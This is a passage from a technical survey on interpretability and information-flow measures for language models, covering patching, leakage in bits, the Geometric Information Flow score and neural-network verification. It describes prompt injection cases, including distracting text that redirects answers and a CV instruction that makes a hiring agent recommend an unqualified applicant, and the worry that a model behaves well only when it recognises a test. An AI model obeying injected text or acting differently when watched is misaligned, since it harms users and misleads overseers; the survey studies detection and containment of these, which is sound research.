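The MLP as a whole doesn't help pass on the position of the name, yet patching one direction in it removed almost half of the lead. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part, which has no effect on its own. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding, since an edit may work through a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

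Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which some of them had developed. They consider the supposed illusions ordinary facts about representations spread over several units. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-coordinate network, removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

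This counterexample works only because the shortened vector no longer has length one. Rescaling it to length one makes the patch give 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction *v* also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the connected parts of both directions are multiples of (0, 2, 1). So the toy network can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones, and the evidence for that has to come from GPT-2.

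Wu and colleagues find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that the graded measure, which tracks the lead in logits, can exaggerate the effect, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three shifts of this size would change the answer. The graded measure is more relevant to noninterference because the observer sees the whole distribution.

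Containment depends on the effect of removing such a direction. In the toy network, projecting out *v* turns (*x*, 0, *x*) into (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output becomes −*x* + *x* = 0. The input no longer has any influence, even though *v* was not its normal path. But the removal works only by cancellation. Suppose the first coordinate also contains an unrelated number *r*, so that *h* = (*x* + *r*, 0, *x*). The original network ignores *r* and still outputs *x*. After the projection, the output is −*r*, so the removal has blocked *x* but made the output depend on *r*. Setting the third coordinate to zero would have blocked *x* without this side effect.

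### Patching against a prompt injection

Patching can also be a containment measure. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied retrieval tasks, such as answering a question about a short story. They patched the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, using 15 datasets and 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

On one of these tasks, patching Pythia-2.8B before layer 13 left its answer unchanged, and patching it after layer 27 produced the first prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model combined the two prompts. If the first prompt asked for a city and the second contained a story about Bob in Paris, the patched model answered "Paris", whatever the second prompt had asked. This worked well in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task tested, which suggests that the model represents the question at the last position in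 the middle layers and retrieves the answer later.

Variengien and Winsor used patching to limit prompt injection. They placed a distracting text between a story and a question about the story's city, to make the model name a different city. An announcement that the next story was located in the other city misled the small model. A Russian sentence naming the other city, repeated seven times, misled the large one. The researchers then took the state at the last position from a single trusted prompt, with the same question but no distraction, and inserted it into the untrusted prompts.

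| Model | Distracting text | Accuracy without the patch | Accuracy with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | None | 97% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M | Next story's city | 0% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-410M | Russian sentence | 84% | 100% |
| Pythia-12B | None | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-12B | Next story's city | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Pythia-12B | Russian sentence | 15.5% | 97.5% |

The patch cuts every path that runs through the last position's earlier states. But in later layers, that position can still attend to the distracting text, whose states the patch doesn't touch. This may be why the small model still failed on 29.5% of prompts with distracting text aimed at it. Similarly, Variengien and Winsor call the control partial because they can't ensure that the model processes the story correctly.

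Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of containment. A direct test would keep the patch and change only the city named in the distracting text to see whether the answer changes. Because the inserted state replaces the user's question, the method is useful in practice only if someone already has a trusted prompt containing the same question.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

A similar question arises in safety testing, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Here the flagged feature is the model's internal representation of being in a test, and the output is its behavior. A developer could estimate a direction for this feature by subtracting the average activations on ordinary conversations from those on obvious tests, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. The developer could then suppress that direction and rerun the same safety tests.

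If the model behaves worse, its good behavior depended on something the edit removed, though not necessarily on recognizing a test. The direction may also capture differences in style and subject between artificial scenarios and ordinary conversations. A large edit might also damage refusals directly, so the developer should repeat the experiment with edits of the same size in random directions.

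If the behavior stays the same, the model may still recognize tests, because later layers can recompute this information from the prompt. The developer can check by keeping the suppression in place and varying the clues in the text, for example by replacing an obviously invented company name with a realistic one. A change in behavior would show that the clues still influence it.

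## Measuring partial leakage in bits

When a system cannot achieve exact noninterference, how much an observer can learn about a secret still matters. Researchers in quantitative information flow aim to compute that amount, as Mestel (2019) explains in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*.

The usual measure is mutual information. If *X* is the secret and *Y* is the output, it is

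I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*),

the average number of bits by which seeing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. A random two-digit number has log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of uncertainty. If an observer can narrow it down to ten equally likely values, 3.32 bits remain and 3.32 have leaked. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) treats noninterference as the special case in which the flow is zero.

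This works only if the rest of the input stays fixed. In the earlier coin-flip example, where the model approves young applicants on heads and old ones on tails, the decision alone carries zero bits about age, but it carries one full bit for someone who knows the coin flip. The bank cares about influence, so it needs the second figure.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) measured leakage from commercial models instructed to keep a two-digit number secret. In the leakiest setting, the text of replies to unrelated requests reduced uncertainty about the number from 6.64 bits to 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both models refused to state the number when asked directly.

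### Average and worst-case leakage

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if the program sometimes reveals the whole secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, made this point with a program like the following, where *x* is a random 64-bit secret:

```
if x mod 8 = 0 then
    y := x
else
    y := 1
```

One time in eight, the observer learns *x* completely. Otherwise, they learn only that *x* is not divisible by 8. A second program always reveals only the first nine bits of *x*.

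| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing *x* from the output | Worst-case leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals *x* if it is divisible by 8 | 8.17 bits | 1/8 | 61 bits |
| Reveals nine bits of *x* | 9 bits | 1/2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |

The first program is slightly safer when measured by mutual information. But if *x* is a cryptographic key, an attacker who sees one output of the first program can guess the key with probability 1/8, and has almost no chance with the second.

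Smith's alternative is to measure how much the output improves the observer's best single guess. The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance of guessing correctly rises. For the first program, the chance rises from 1/2⁶⁴ to about 1/2³, a factor of 2⁶¹. The worst case over all probability distributions of the secret has a simple formula:

worst-case leakage = log₂ Σ (over outputs *y*) maxₓ P(*y* | *x*).

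*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) proves that this quantity also applies when an observer wants to guess something that depends on the secret, such as whether a key is even. A leakage of ℓ bits raises the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most 2^ℓ. The leakage is never lower than the mutual information.

This measure still averages over outputs. Suppose a model reveals whether an applicant is old or young in one reply out of 1,000, at random, and gives the same neutral reply otherwise. The mutual information is 0.001 bits for equally common age groups, and the worst-case leakage is log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits. Issa and colleagues accept this because they assume the designer tolerates very unlikely disclosures. A designer who doesn't can use a limit like the one in differential privacy, which applies to every output. The model in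 this example violates any such limit, since a reply that reveals old age has zero probability for a young applicant.

Someone with the model's weights can compute the worst-case leakage through one next token exactly if the list of possible secrets is short. They run the model once per secret, add up each token's highest probability across the runs, and take the logarithm of the sum. Whole replies have too many possible outputs to compute this sum. Estimating the leakage from samples doesn't avoid the problem, because Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and also increases as the rarest secret becomes less likely.

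### Geometric Information Flow

Štorek and colleagues avoid listing secrets and outputs by studying small changes around one prompt. Their measure, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), concerns the influence of a span of input tokens on one generated token. It uses four ingredients:

1. **A random perturbation.** The embeddings of the span's tokens form one long vector. GIF adds Gaussian noise *U* to it, with mean zero and variance τ in every coordinate, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.
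2. **The Jacobian.** The matrix *J* contains the derivatives of the model's final internal vector with respect to the span's embeddings. A small perturbation *u* moves that vector by about *Ju*, and the output matrix *W* turns this into a change of *WJu* in the logits.
3. **The Fisher matrix.** If *p* is the next-token distribution, *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ describes how strongly a small change in the logits moves the distribution.
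4. **The pulled-back matrix.** *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ* combines the other matrices, so it gives the effect on the output directly in terms of the perturbation of the span.

In the simplest case, the model chooses between two tokens, "approved" with probability *p* and "declined" with probability 1 − *p*. If the difference between their logits changes by δ, the Fisher matrix gives an effect of *p*(1 − *p*)δ². This is 0.25δ² when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099δ² when one has probability 0.99, about 25 times less. For any perturbation, ½*u*ᵀ*Mu* approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

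The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the random perturbation and the sampled token. Computing it exactly would require averaging the model's output over all perturbations. Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that multiplies *U* by a fixed matrix and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1. They choose the matrix so that small perturbations have the same effect as in the model. The mutual information of this channel has an exact formula, which is the GIF score:

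½ log₂ det(*I* + τ*M*) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ),

where *I* is the identity matrix and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *M*. Each eigenvalue measures the output's sensitivity to one direction of perturbation.

In one dimension, *M* is a single number *m* and the score is ½ log₂(1 + τ*m*). If τ*m* = 3, the score is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. The signal then has variance 3 and the noise variance 1, so the standard deviation of the channel's output is twice that of the noise alone. If τ*m* = 15, the score is 2 bits. If *m* = 0, small perturbations have no first-order effect on the output and the score is zero.

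The secret in this calculation is the random perturbation, not the text. Replacing "60" with "30" in an application moves the embedding by a large, specific amount, often to a point the noise would almost never reach. The score therefore does not measure how many bits an observer learns about the applicant's age.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF is locally sound:

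I(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + *o*(τ) as τ → 0,

where *Y* is the sampled token and *o*(τ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ. The theorem assumes local regularity, meaning that for every perturbation δ up to some radius *r*, the linear approximation *J*δ is wrong by at most *K*‖δ‖² for some constant *K*.

The proof starts by writing the mutual information as the average divergence between each perturbed distribution and the mean of all of them. Replacing this mean with the distribution for the original prompt cannot decrease the average, and it removes the part that is hard to compute. For small τ, the new average is (τ/2) tr *M*, where tr *M* is the sum of the eigenvalues of *M*, plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. With natural logarithms used for both, the first term differs from the GIF score by at most a multiple of τ².

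The proof assistant Lean has checked the complete argument, confirming that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. This check doesn't involve any trained model or provide values of *r* and *K* for one. The theorem also gives no numerical bound on the error at a particular τ, so it can't certify that a given prompt leaks less than, for example, 0.1 bits.

A score of zero also does not prove no influence. In one of the paper's cases, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that omitted a home address. GIF gave the address a score of zero, whereas the last layer's attention assigned it 9% of the influence. Štorek and colleagues present this as evidence that GIF can "certify zero flow", but the theorem implies only that the flow shrinks faster than τ.

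The working system also replaces the GIF score with an estimate of tr *M*. Calculating tr *M* exactly takes one backward pass for each entry of the model's final internal vector, or 2,880 to 5,376 passes in the larger models tested. Hutch++ needs only a few random vectors, because the average of *z*ᵀ*Mz* over suitable random vectors *z* equals tr *M*. The proof of the resulting error bound was also checked in Lean, but it assumes the published accuracy guarantee for Hutch++.

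In a test on 150 generated tokens, even the setting that used the least compute ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.957. The scores themselves were less accurate, with a relative error of 63% in that setting and 36% in the one that used the most compute.

### A hiring assistant and three benchmarks

The paper's main example is an agent that screens job applicants. Its system prompt requires five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has only two years of JavaScript experience, but their CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to the rest of the text.

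The order of these numbers is more informative than their size, so the evaluation uses only their rankings. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 15.6 bits. A value of 82 bits must therefore either be a total over several tokens or be more than an observer could learn.

Štorek and colleagues tested the rankings on agents built from six open-weight models. The benchmarks AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, and AgentDAM tests whether agents disclose private data. For each action, GIF ranked the input tokens by their influence, and the share of injected or private tokens among the top *k* was the warning score. The table shows the chance that a run with a violation received a higher warning score than a run without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The two baselines are RTBAS, which uses attention, and a method that uses only the gradient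 of the generated token's logit.

| Method | AgentDojo, *k* = 5 / 50 | MSB, *k* = 5 / 50 | AgentDAM, *k* = 5 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.75 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
| Gradient of one logit | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.74 |
| RTBAS | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.57 |

GIF clearly beat attention on average, though RTBAS did better on AgentDojo with Gemma 4 31B. The simple gradient came very close to GIF, so most of the practical benefit comes from using derivatives, and the Fisher matrix adds little to the ranking. On a sample of runs, GIF also beat GPT-5.5 at finding the relevant tokens, averaging 0.80 against 0.73 at *k* = 5 and 0.91 against 0.87 at *k* = 50, at about a ninth of the cost.

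An agent often has to use untrusted text, so a high score doesn't mean the influence is harmful. Štorek and colleagues therefore gave the highest-ranked spans to a second language model, which decided whether to allow the action. This worked about as well as or better than showing that model the entire run, and it used roughly a third as many tokens on the two injection benchmarks.

The benchmarks record only whether an attack succeeded or private data appeared in the output, so they miss influence that causes neither. In one AgentDojo run, an injected instruction made the agent send an email to the attacker's address, but with the wrong contents. The benchmark counted the attack as a failure, while GIF traced 31% of the flow into the address to the injection.

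When a different model, Qwen 3 0.6B, analyzed runs that GPT-OSS-120B had generated, the detection score changed by less than one percentage point. GIF can therefore be used without access to the original model's weights. But the result also suggests that the rankings mostly reflect relationships in the text that many models pick up, so they are weak evidence about which internal routes a particular model uses.

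### From a span to one internal feature

The bank wants to measure the influence of a feature *f* inside its model, such as the component of the residual stream along an age direction. It can adapt GIF by adding the Gaussian noise to *f* at one site instead of to the embeddings. If *g* is the vector of derivatives of the logits with respect to *f*, the matrix *M* becomes the number *m* = *g*ᵀ*Fg*, and the score is ½ log₂(1 + τ*m*).

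This adaptation is an inference from the paper, which covers only spans of input text. The proof should carry over if the later layers satisfy the same regularity assumption, but the Lean theorem doesn't include this case. The calculation takes less compute than for a span because one derivative through the later layers gives *g* exactly, without Hutch++.

Suppose the model chooses between "approved" and "declined", and raising *f* by 1 changes the difference between their logits by 2. If both answers have probability 1/2, then *m* = 0.25 × 2² = 1, and τ = 3 gives a score of 1 bit. The true mutual information is about 0.53 bits, because a choice between two words can't carry as much as the Gaussian channel. If one answer has probability 0.99, the same feature scores 0.08 bits.

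Choosing τ is difficult because the theorem applies as τ approaches zero, where every score also approaches zero. The natural choice is the variance of *f* across real applications, but that may be far too large for the linear approximation. The score also omits whatever the model encodes about age in other directions, as any coordinate-level measure does.

### Influence that begins at a threshold

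A local score can miss a feature that has no effect until it passes a threshold. Suppose the logit of "declined" minus the logit of "approved" is

−5 + 10 · max(0, *f* − 1).

The model declines with probability 0.7% at *f* = 0 and 99.3% at *f* = 2. Yet the derivative at *f* = 0 is zero, so the score is zero for every τ. The example also meets the regularity assumption, since the linear approximation is exact for all changes smaller than 1.

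If *f* takes only the values 0 and 2 in real applications, the bank can run the model with each value and calculate the leakage exactly. The table gives the results in bits for two populations that are otherwise identical.

| Measure | Half the applications have *f* = 2 | One application in 1,000 has *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local score at *f* = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| Worst-case leakage | 0.99 | 0.99 |

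The local score does not detect the influence in either population, and mutual information barely detects it when the high value is rare. Worst-case leakage detects it in both because it does not depend on how often each value occurs, but measuring it requires knowing which values to try.

Trained models behave somewhat like this. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's and measured the change in output. The output stayed nearly constant across large regions and changed sharply at their boundaries. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models, and seemed to separate texts with different meanings. A local score is therefore likely to be low for an input well inside a region, even if a realistic change in the feature would cross a boundary.

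The opposite error can occur near a boundary. In the example, the model is undecided at *f* = 1.5, where *m* = 25, so τ = 0.12 is enough to give a full bit. The same feature can therefore score very differently for two applicants, so a low score on one application is weak evidence about others.

### Decodable but not used

GIF and patching both measure how a change affects the output, whereas a probe shows only that a feature is readable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well just by memorizing individual words. Researchers check for this by training the probe on random labels.

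A probe gives only a lower limit on the information an internal state contains about the feature, but containment also requires an upper limit. If all of the feature's influence on the output passes through that one state, the output can't contain more information about the feature than the state does, so an upper limit for the state also limits leakage.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of measurement in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to judge whether statements were true or false, but instructed it to answer incorrectly. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by alignment with a probe for truth, and again by the average size of the derivative of the true-or-false margin. The second ranking is close to the adapted GIF score but omits the Fisher matrix. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

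Ablating latents that appeared on both lists changed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random sets changed 1%. The probe-only latents changed the probe's reading much more than the shared ones did. An engineer who used the probe to choose which latents to remove could therefore see its reading change substantially while most of the model's answers stayed the same.

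A model may use a readable feature even if removing it has no measured effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets correctly. A probe's estimate of the nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on the harder tasks. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. But further interventions on queries and keys showed that the depth directions help determine where attention goes, so the models probably use them.

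Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, tested the difference between presence and use in a setting where the right answer is known. They generated token sequences from a hidden state with two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable. Small networks first learned to predict the next token, which required keeping track of both. Further training then rewarded answers that depended only on the task variable. Li and colleagues measured three quantities, each relative to the network before this further training:

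- how well a linear probe could recover the nuisance variable
- how much the network's decision changed between two sequences that differed only in their nuisance symbols
- how much of the variance in the activations the nuisance variable occupied

The second measurement is a concept-level test, which is possible here because the researchers wrote the process that generates the text.

After supervised fine-tuning of a transformer on example answers, the probe still recovered the nuisance information relevant to the next token with 98% of its original accuracy, but the effect on decisions had fallen to 15%. The network still used this information to predict ordinary tokens, so whether a feature is in use depends on which output one observes. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model reached the same reward but left the effect on decisions at 100%, so good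 task performance did not show whether the nuisance variable still influenced the decision.

The clearest case was a recurrent network, which carries a single state from token to token. Li and colleagues examined a part of the nuisance information that affects only later tokens. After fine-tuning, about half of it could still be decoded from the state, but the network's own updating process used it only 1% as much as before, so they describe it as "encoded but no longer used". Information was completely erased only after long training with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and only if it was not needed for the reward or next-token prediction.

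A feature's variance doesn't measure how much the network uses it either. Li and colleagues scaled the nuisance component of a trained network down to a tenth and adjusted the next step to compensate. The component's share of the variance fell by a factor of 20 to 100, while the probe's accuracy and the component's effect on decisions stayed the same. A bank that saw the age component shrink during training therefore could not conclude that age mattered less.

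These exact measurements come from small networks and artificial data. In three pairs of Qwen models, information about the hidden state stayed mostly decodable after post-training, but the researchers did not measure how large such effects are on natural tasks. Further training can also bring unused information back into use. When the researchers froze the networks and trained a new linear output on them, that output could often learn to read the nuisance variable, though more slowly where the variable accounted for less variance. A low measured influence applies only to the current weights and the chosen output, so the bank would have to repeat the measurement after any further training.

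## Proving that a feature has no influence

Tests and local measurements leave most pairs of runs unexamined, so establishing noninterference requires a proof. With self-composition, the engineer places two copies of the network N side by side and gives both the same public inputs *p*. One copy gets the secret *s* and the other gets an independent secret *s*′. A final layer subtracts one output from the other:

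D(*p*, *s*, *s*′) = N(*p*, *s*) − N(*p*, *s*′).

Noninterference holds exactly when D is zero for all *p*, *s* and *s*′. In the earlier network with two numbers, the output is 1.5*f* + *g*. If *g* is public and *f* is secret, D = 1.5(*f* − *f*′), which is nonzero whenever *f* and *f*′ differ. If the bank sets *f* to zero before the layer, D = *g* − *g* = 0.

If the flagged feature is a coordinate inside the network, only the layers after it need a second copy. Both copies start from the same activation vector, except that the flagged coordinate is *v* in one and *v*′ in the other. If the feature is a concept such as age, the engineer would also need a formula that generates the pairs of texts.

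### How hard the problem is

In September 2026, Wurm proved that deciding noninterference is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Given a network N with *n* real-valued inputs and a list of the public ones, the problem is to decide whether N(*x*) = N(*x*′) for all *x* and *x*′ that agree on the public inputs.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is co-NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in that class. An algorithm that solved such a problem quickly in all cases would prove that P = NP.

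To show that noninterference is in co-NP, Wurm reduces it to network equivalence, the problem of deciding whether two networks compute the same function. Both networks take the inputs (*p*, *s*, *s*′), but one computes N(*p*, *s*) and the other computes N(*p*, *s*′). They are equivalent exactly when N satisfies noninterference. If they aren't, the evidence is a list of which ReLU neurons are active at some input where the outputs differ. With this list fixed, both networks are linear, so linear programming can quickly confirm that such an input exists.

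For the other half of the proof, he encodes a logical formula as a network. The formula has *m* clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals to be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. All inputs are secret, so noninterference simply means that the network's output is constant. He builds the network as follows:

- Each variable *a* has one input *z*. The literal "*a*" gets the value 2·ReLU(*z* − ½) − 2·ReLU(*z* − 1), which rises from 0 at *z* = ½ to 1 at *z* = 1. The literal "not *a*" gets the mirror image, which falls from 1 at *z* = 0 to 0 at *z* = ½.
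- Each clause gets the sum of its literals' values, capped at 1.
- *M* is the sum of the clause values, and the output is ReLU(*M* − (*m* − 1)).

When every input is 0 or 1, *M* is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers *M*. If no assignment satisfies the formula, *M* is therefore at most *m* − 1 everywhere, and the output is always 0. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 1 at that assignment and 0 when every input is ½. For example, suppose the formula has two clauses, one requiring *a* and the other requiring "not *a*". Then *m* = 2 and *M* never exceeds 1, so the output is always 0. Without the second clause, *m* = 1 and the output rises to 1 at *z* = 1.

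The network is therefore constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Any procedure that decides noninterference could also decide unsatisfiability, which is co-NP-complete.

This is a worst-case result. For some networks, it is easy to prove that a feature has no influence, for example by induction over the layers of a masked transformer. The definition covers all real-valued inputs, so a violation may involve a vector that no token produces. The proof of membership in co-NP requires piecewise linear activations, so it doesn't apply to softmax attention.

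### Adding a tolerance

Wurm considers exact noninterference too strict for trained models, so he prefers output indistinguishability, the comparison of two groups' outputs described earlier. For every output of one group, there must be a close output in the other, so the condition alternates "for every" with "there is". Refuting it requires an input and a proof that its output is far from every output of the other group, which is itself a universal claim. Checking the condition is therefore a problem in Π₂ᴾ, one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm conjectures, but has not proved, that the problem is complete for that class.

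The bank instead needs the tolerance for individual pairs:

|N(*p*, *s*) − N(*p*, *s*′)| ≤ ε for all *p*, *s* and *s*′.

This condition uses only "for all" quantifiers, so Wurm's general lemma for piecewise linear networks puts the problem in co-NP. It is no easier than the exact version, because with ε = ½ the formula network passes exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, the network's output takes both the values 0 and 1. So the tolerance alone does not move the problem to a higher complexity class.

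### Two-run properties in existing verifiers

Neural network verifiers typically check whether an output condition holds for every input in a box, where each input number has a lower and an upper limit. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, showed how to use such tools to check properties that compare several runs. They attach two small, hand-built networks to copies of the original network. One generates the inputs to compare, and the other computes a number that is nonnegative exactly when the copies' outputs meet the condition. Both use standard components, for example computing max(*a*, *b*) as ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b*. For the bank, the input network would turn (*p*, *s*, *s*′) into the two applications, and the output network would compute ε minus the largest difference between their outputs.

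Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, used self-composition to test fairness with the verifier Marabou. Their networks had at most 50 neurons and took tables of personal data as input. The property requires that, if the probability of the network's most likely class is above a chosen threshold, changing the sensitive attribute while keeping the other attributes within a tolerance does not change the class. They bounded the final softmax using a sigmoid approximated by 35 straight segments.

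| Dataset | Attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

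COMPAS is a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The last two COMPAS rows show how much longer a proof can take than finding one violating pair.

The German Credit result for age is close to what the bank wants. The network has two classes, so a threshold of 0.5 covers nearly every application. But age is a separate numerical input to that network, whereas a language model infers it from text. The property also concerns only the predicted class, not its probability.

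### How bounds loosen with depth

An exact verifier may have to consider every ReLU neuron as both active and inactive, so each neuron can double the work. For larger networks, researchers use bound propagation, which computes limits on each number from the limits on the numbers before it. The true range always lies within the computed limits, but the limits can be too wide to prove anything.

Suppose a secret can shift two coordinates, *a* and *b*, by any amount from −1 to 1. Each layer replaces them with (*a* + *b*)/2 and (*a* − *b*)/2. After two layers they are *a*/2 and *b*/2, so the secret's influence has halved. But a verifier that stores only an interval for each coordinate doesn't detect this. Given two inputs between −1 and 1, it computes that half their sum and half their difference also lie between −1 and 1, so its intervals never shrink.

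| Layers | Largest true shift | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.000015 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.001, the 32-layer network is safe, but the interval bound can't prove it.

Linear bound propagation, used in the verifier CROWN, expresses each bound as a linear formula in earlier values. It would give an exact answer for this example because every layer is linear, but a ReLU neuron reintroduces the problem. For *x* between −1 and 1, the usual upper bound on ReLU(*x*) is the line (*x* + 1)/2, and the lower bound is a line λ*x* with λ between 0 and 1. If both copies in a self-composition compute ReLU(*x*) from the same public *x*, the true difference between them is 0, but the upper bound on it is (*x* + 1)/2 − λ*x*, which is 0.5 even with the best choice, λ = ½.

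If the secret can't affect a value, the verifier can avoid this error by computing that value only once. In a transformer without a mask, this helps little after the secret enters, because attention spreads the secret's influence to every later position. Boetius and Leue therefore acknowledge that general verifiers don't remove the need for specialized methods.

### Bounds through attention

Attention multiplies two varying numbers at two points, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Suppose a number *t* between −1 and 1 sets a weight to 0.5 + 0.25*t* and the corresponding value to 1 − *t*. The weight can reach 0.75 and the value can reach 2, so bounding them separately gives a limit of 1.5 for their product. But raising *t* increases the weight and lowers the value, and the product never exceeds 0.5625.

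*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the main obstacle to computing an attention head's exact worst case is the product of queries and keys, not the softmax. If the query is fixed and the keys vary within boxes or ellipsoids, computing the worst case takes polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens in boxes. Changing a marked span leaves first-layer queries outside the span fixed, which is the easy case. By later layers, positions outside the span may have attended to it, so their queries can vary as well.

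For the hard case, Ataei constructs an upper bound by considering scores and values together. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. Making the perturbation ten times smaller reduces the change in the output about tenfold and the limit on the error about a hundredfold. On every head of GPT-2 small, this bound was tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It can apply to a head's output along any chosen direction, so the bank could bound how much one head's output changes along the age direction. The bound would not cover other heads or later layers.

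The largest models in this line of work have a few hundred million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied BERT-tiny, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). They let every entry of the token embeddings vary by up to ε and certified statements about attention, such as which token a head attends to most.

Earlier work had found that two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small detect repeated names. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified that one head kept its main target on all 60 test prompts, but could certify the same for the other on only one prompt. Even without perturbation, this second head attended to the expected token on only 36 prompts.

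For results that span several layers, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds a term for its error. This term is an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The error could be larger between the samples, so these results are strong evidence rather than proof, although a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. A closed-form bound is available but looser. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while the search found no counterexample in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

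The neighborhoods are also very small. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certificate of this size doesn't cover changing a single word. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) points out that existing guarantees for full-size language models concern wrappers, prompt distributions, tests or logs of actions, not the worst case of the transformer's own computation.

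### Proofs that use an understanding of the mechanism

A proof can be shorter if it uses knowledge of how a network solves its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

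The simplest proof of accuracy runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A much shorter proof separates the routes through the head from the route that bypasses it. This proof uses the fact that if the model is right on certain related sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the original sequence. The shortest proofs in the table also replace parts of the model with simpler approximations.

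| Proof | Proved accuracy, average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | about 2²⁵ |
| Further simplifications | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

Gross and colleagues assume that the parts an explanation leaves out take the values that would harm accuracy most, a method they call pessimal ablation. Unlike ordinary ablation, it doesn't depend on choosing a single replacement value. But the worst cases of several small errors can add up even when the actual errors mostly cancel. When they approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the combined error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They expect such errors to be a major obstacle in larger networks.

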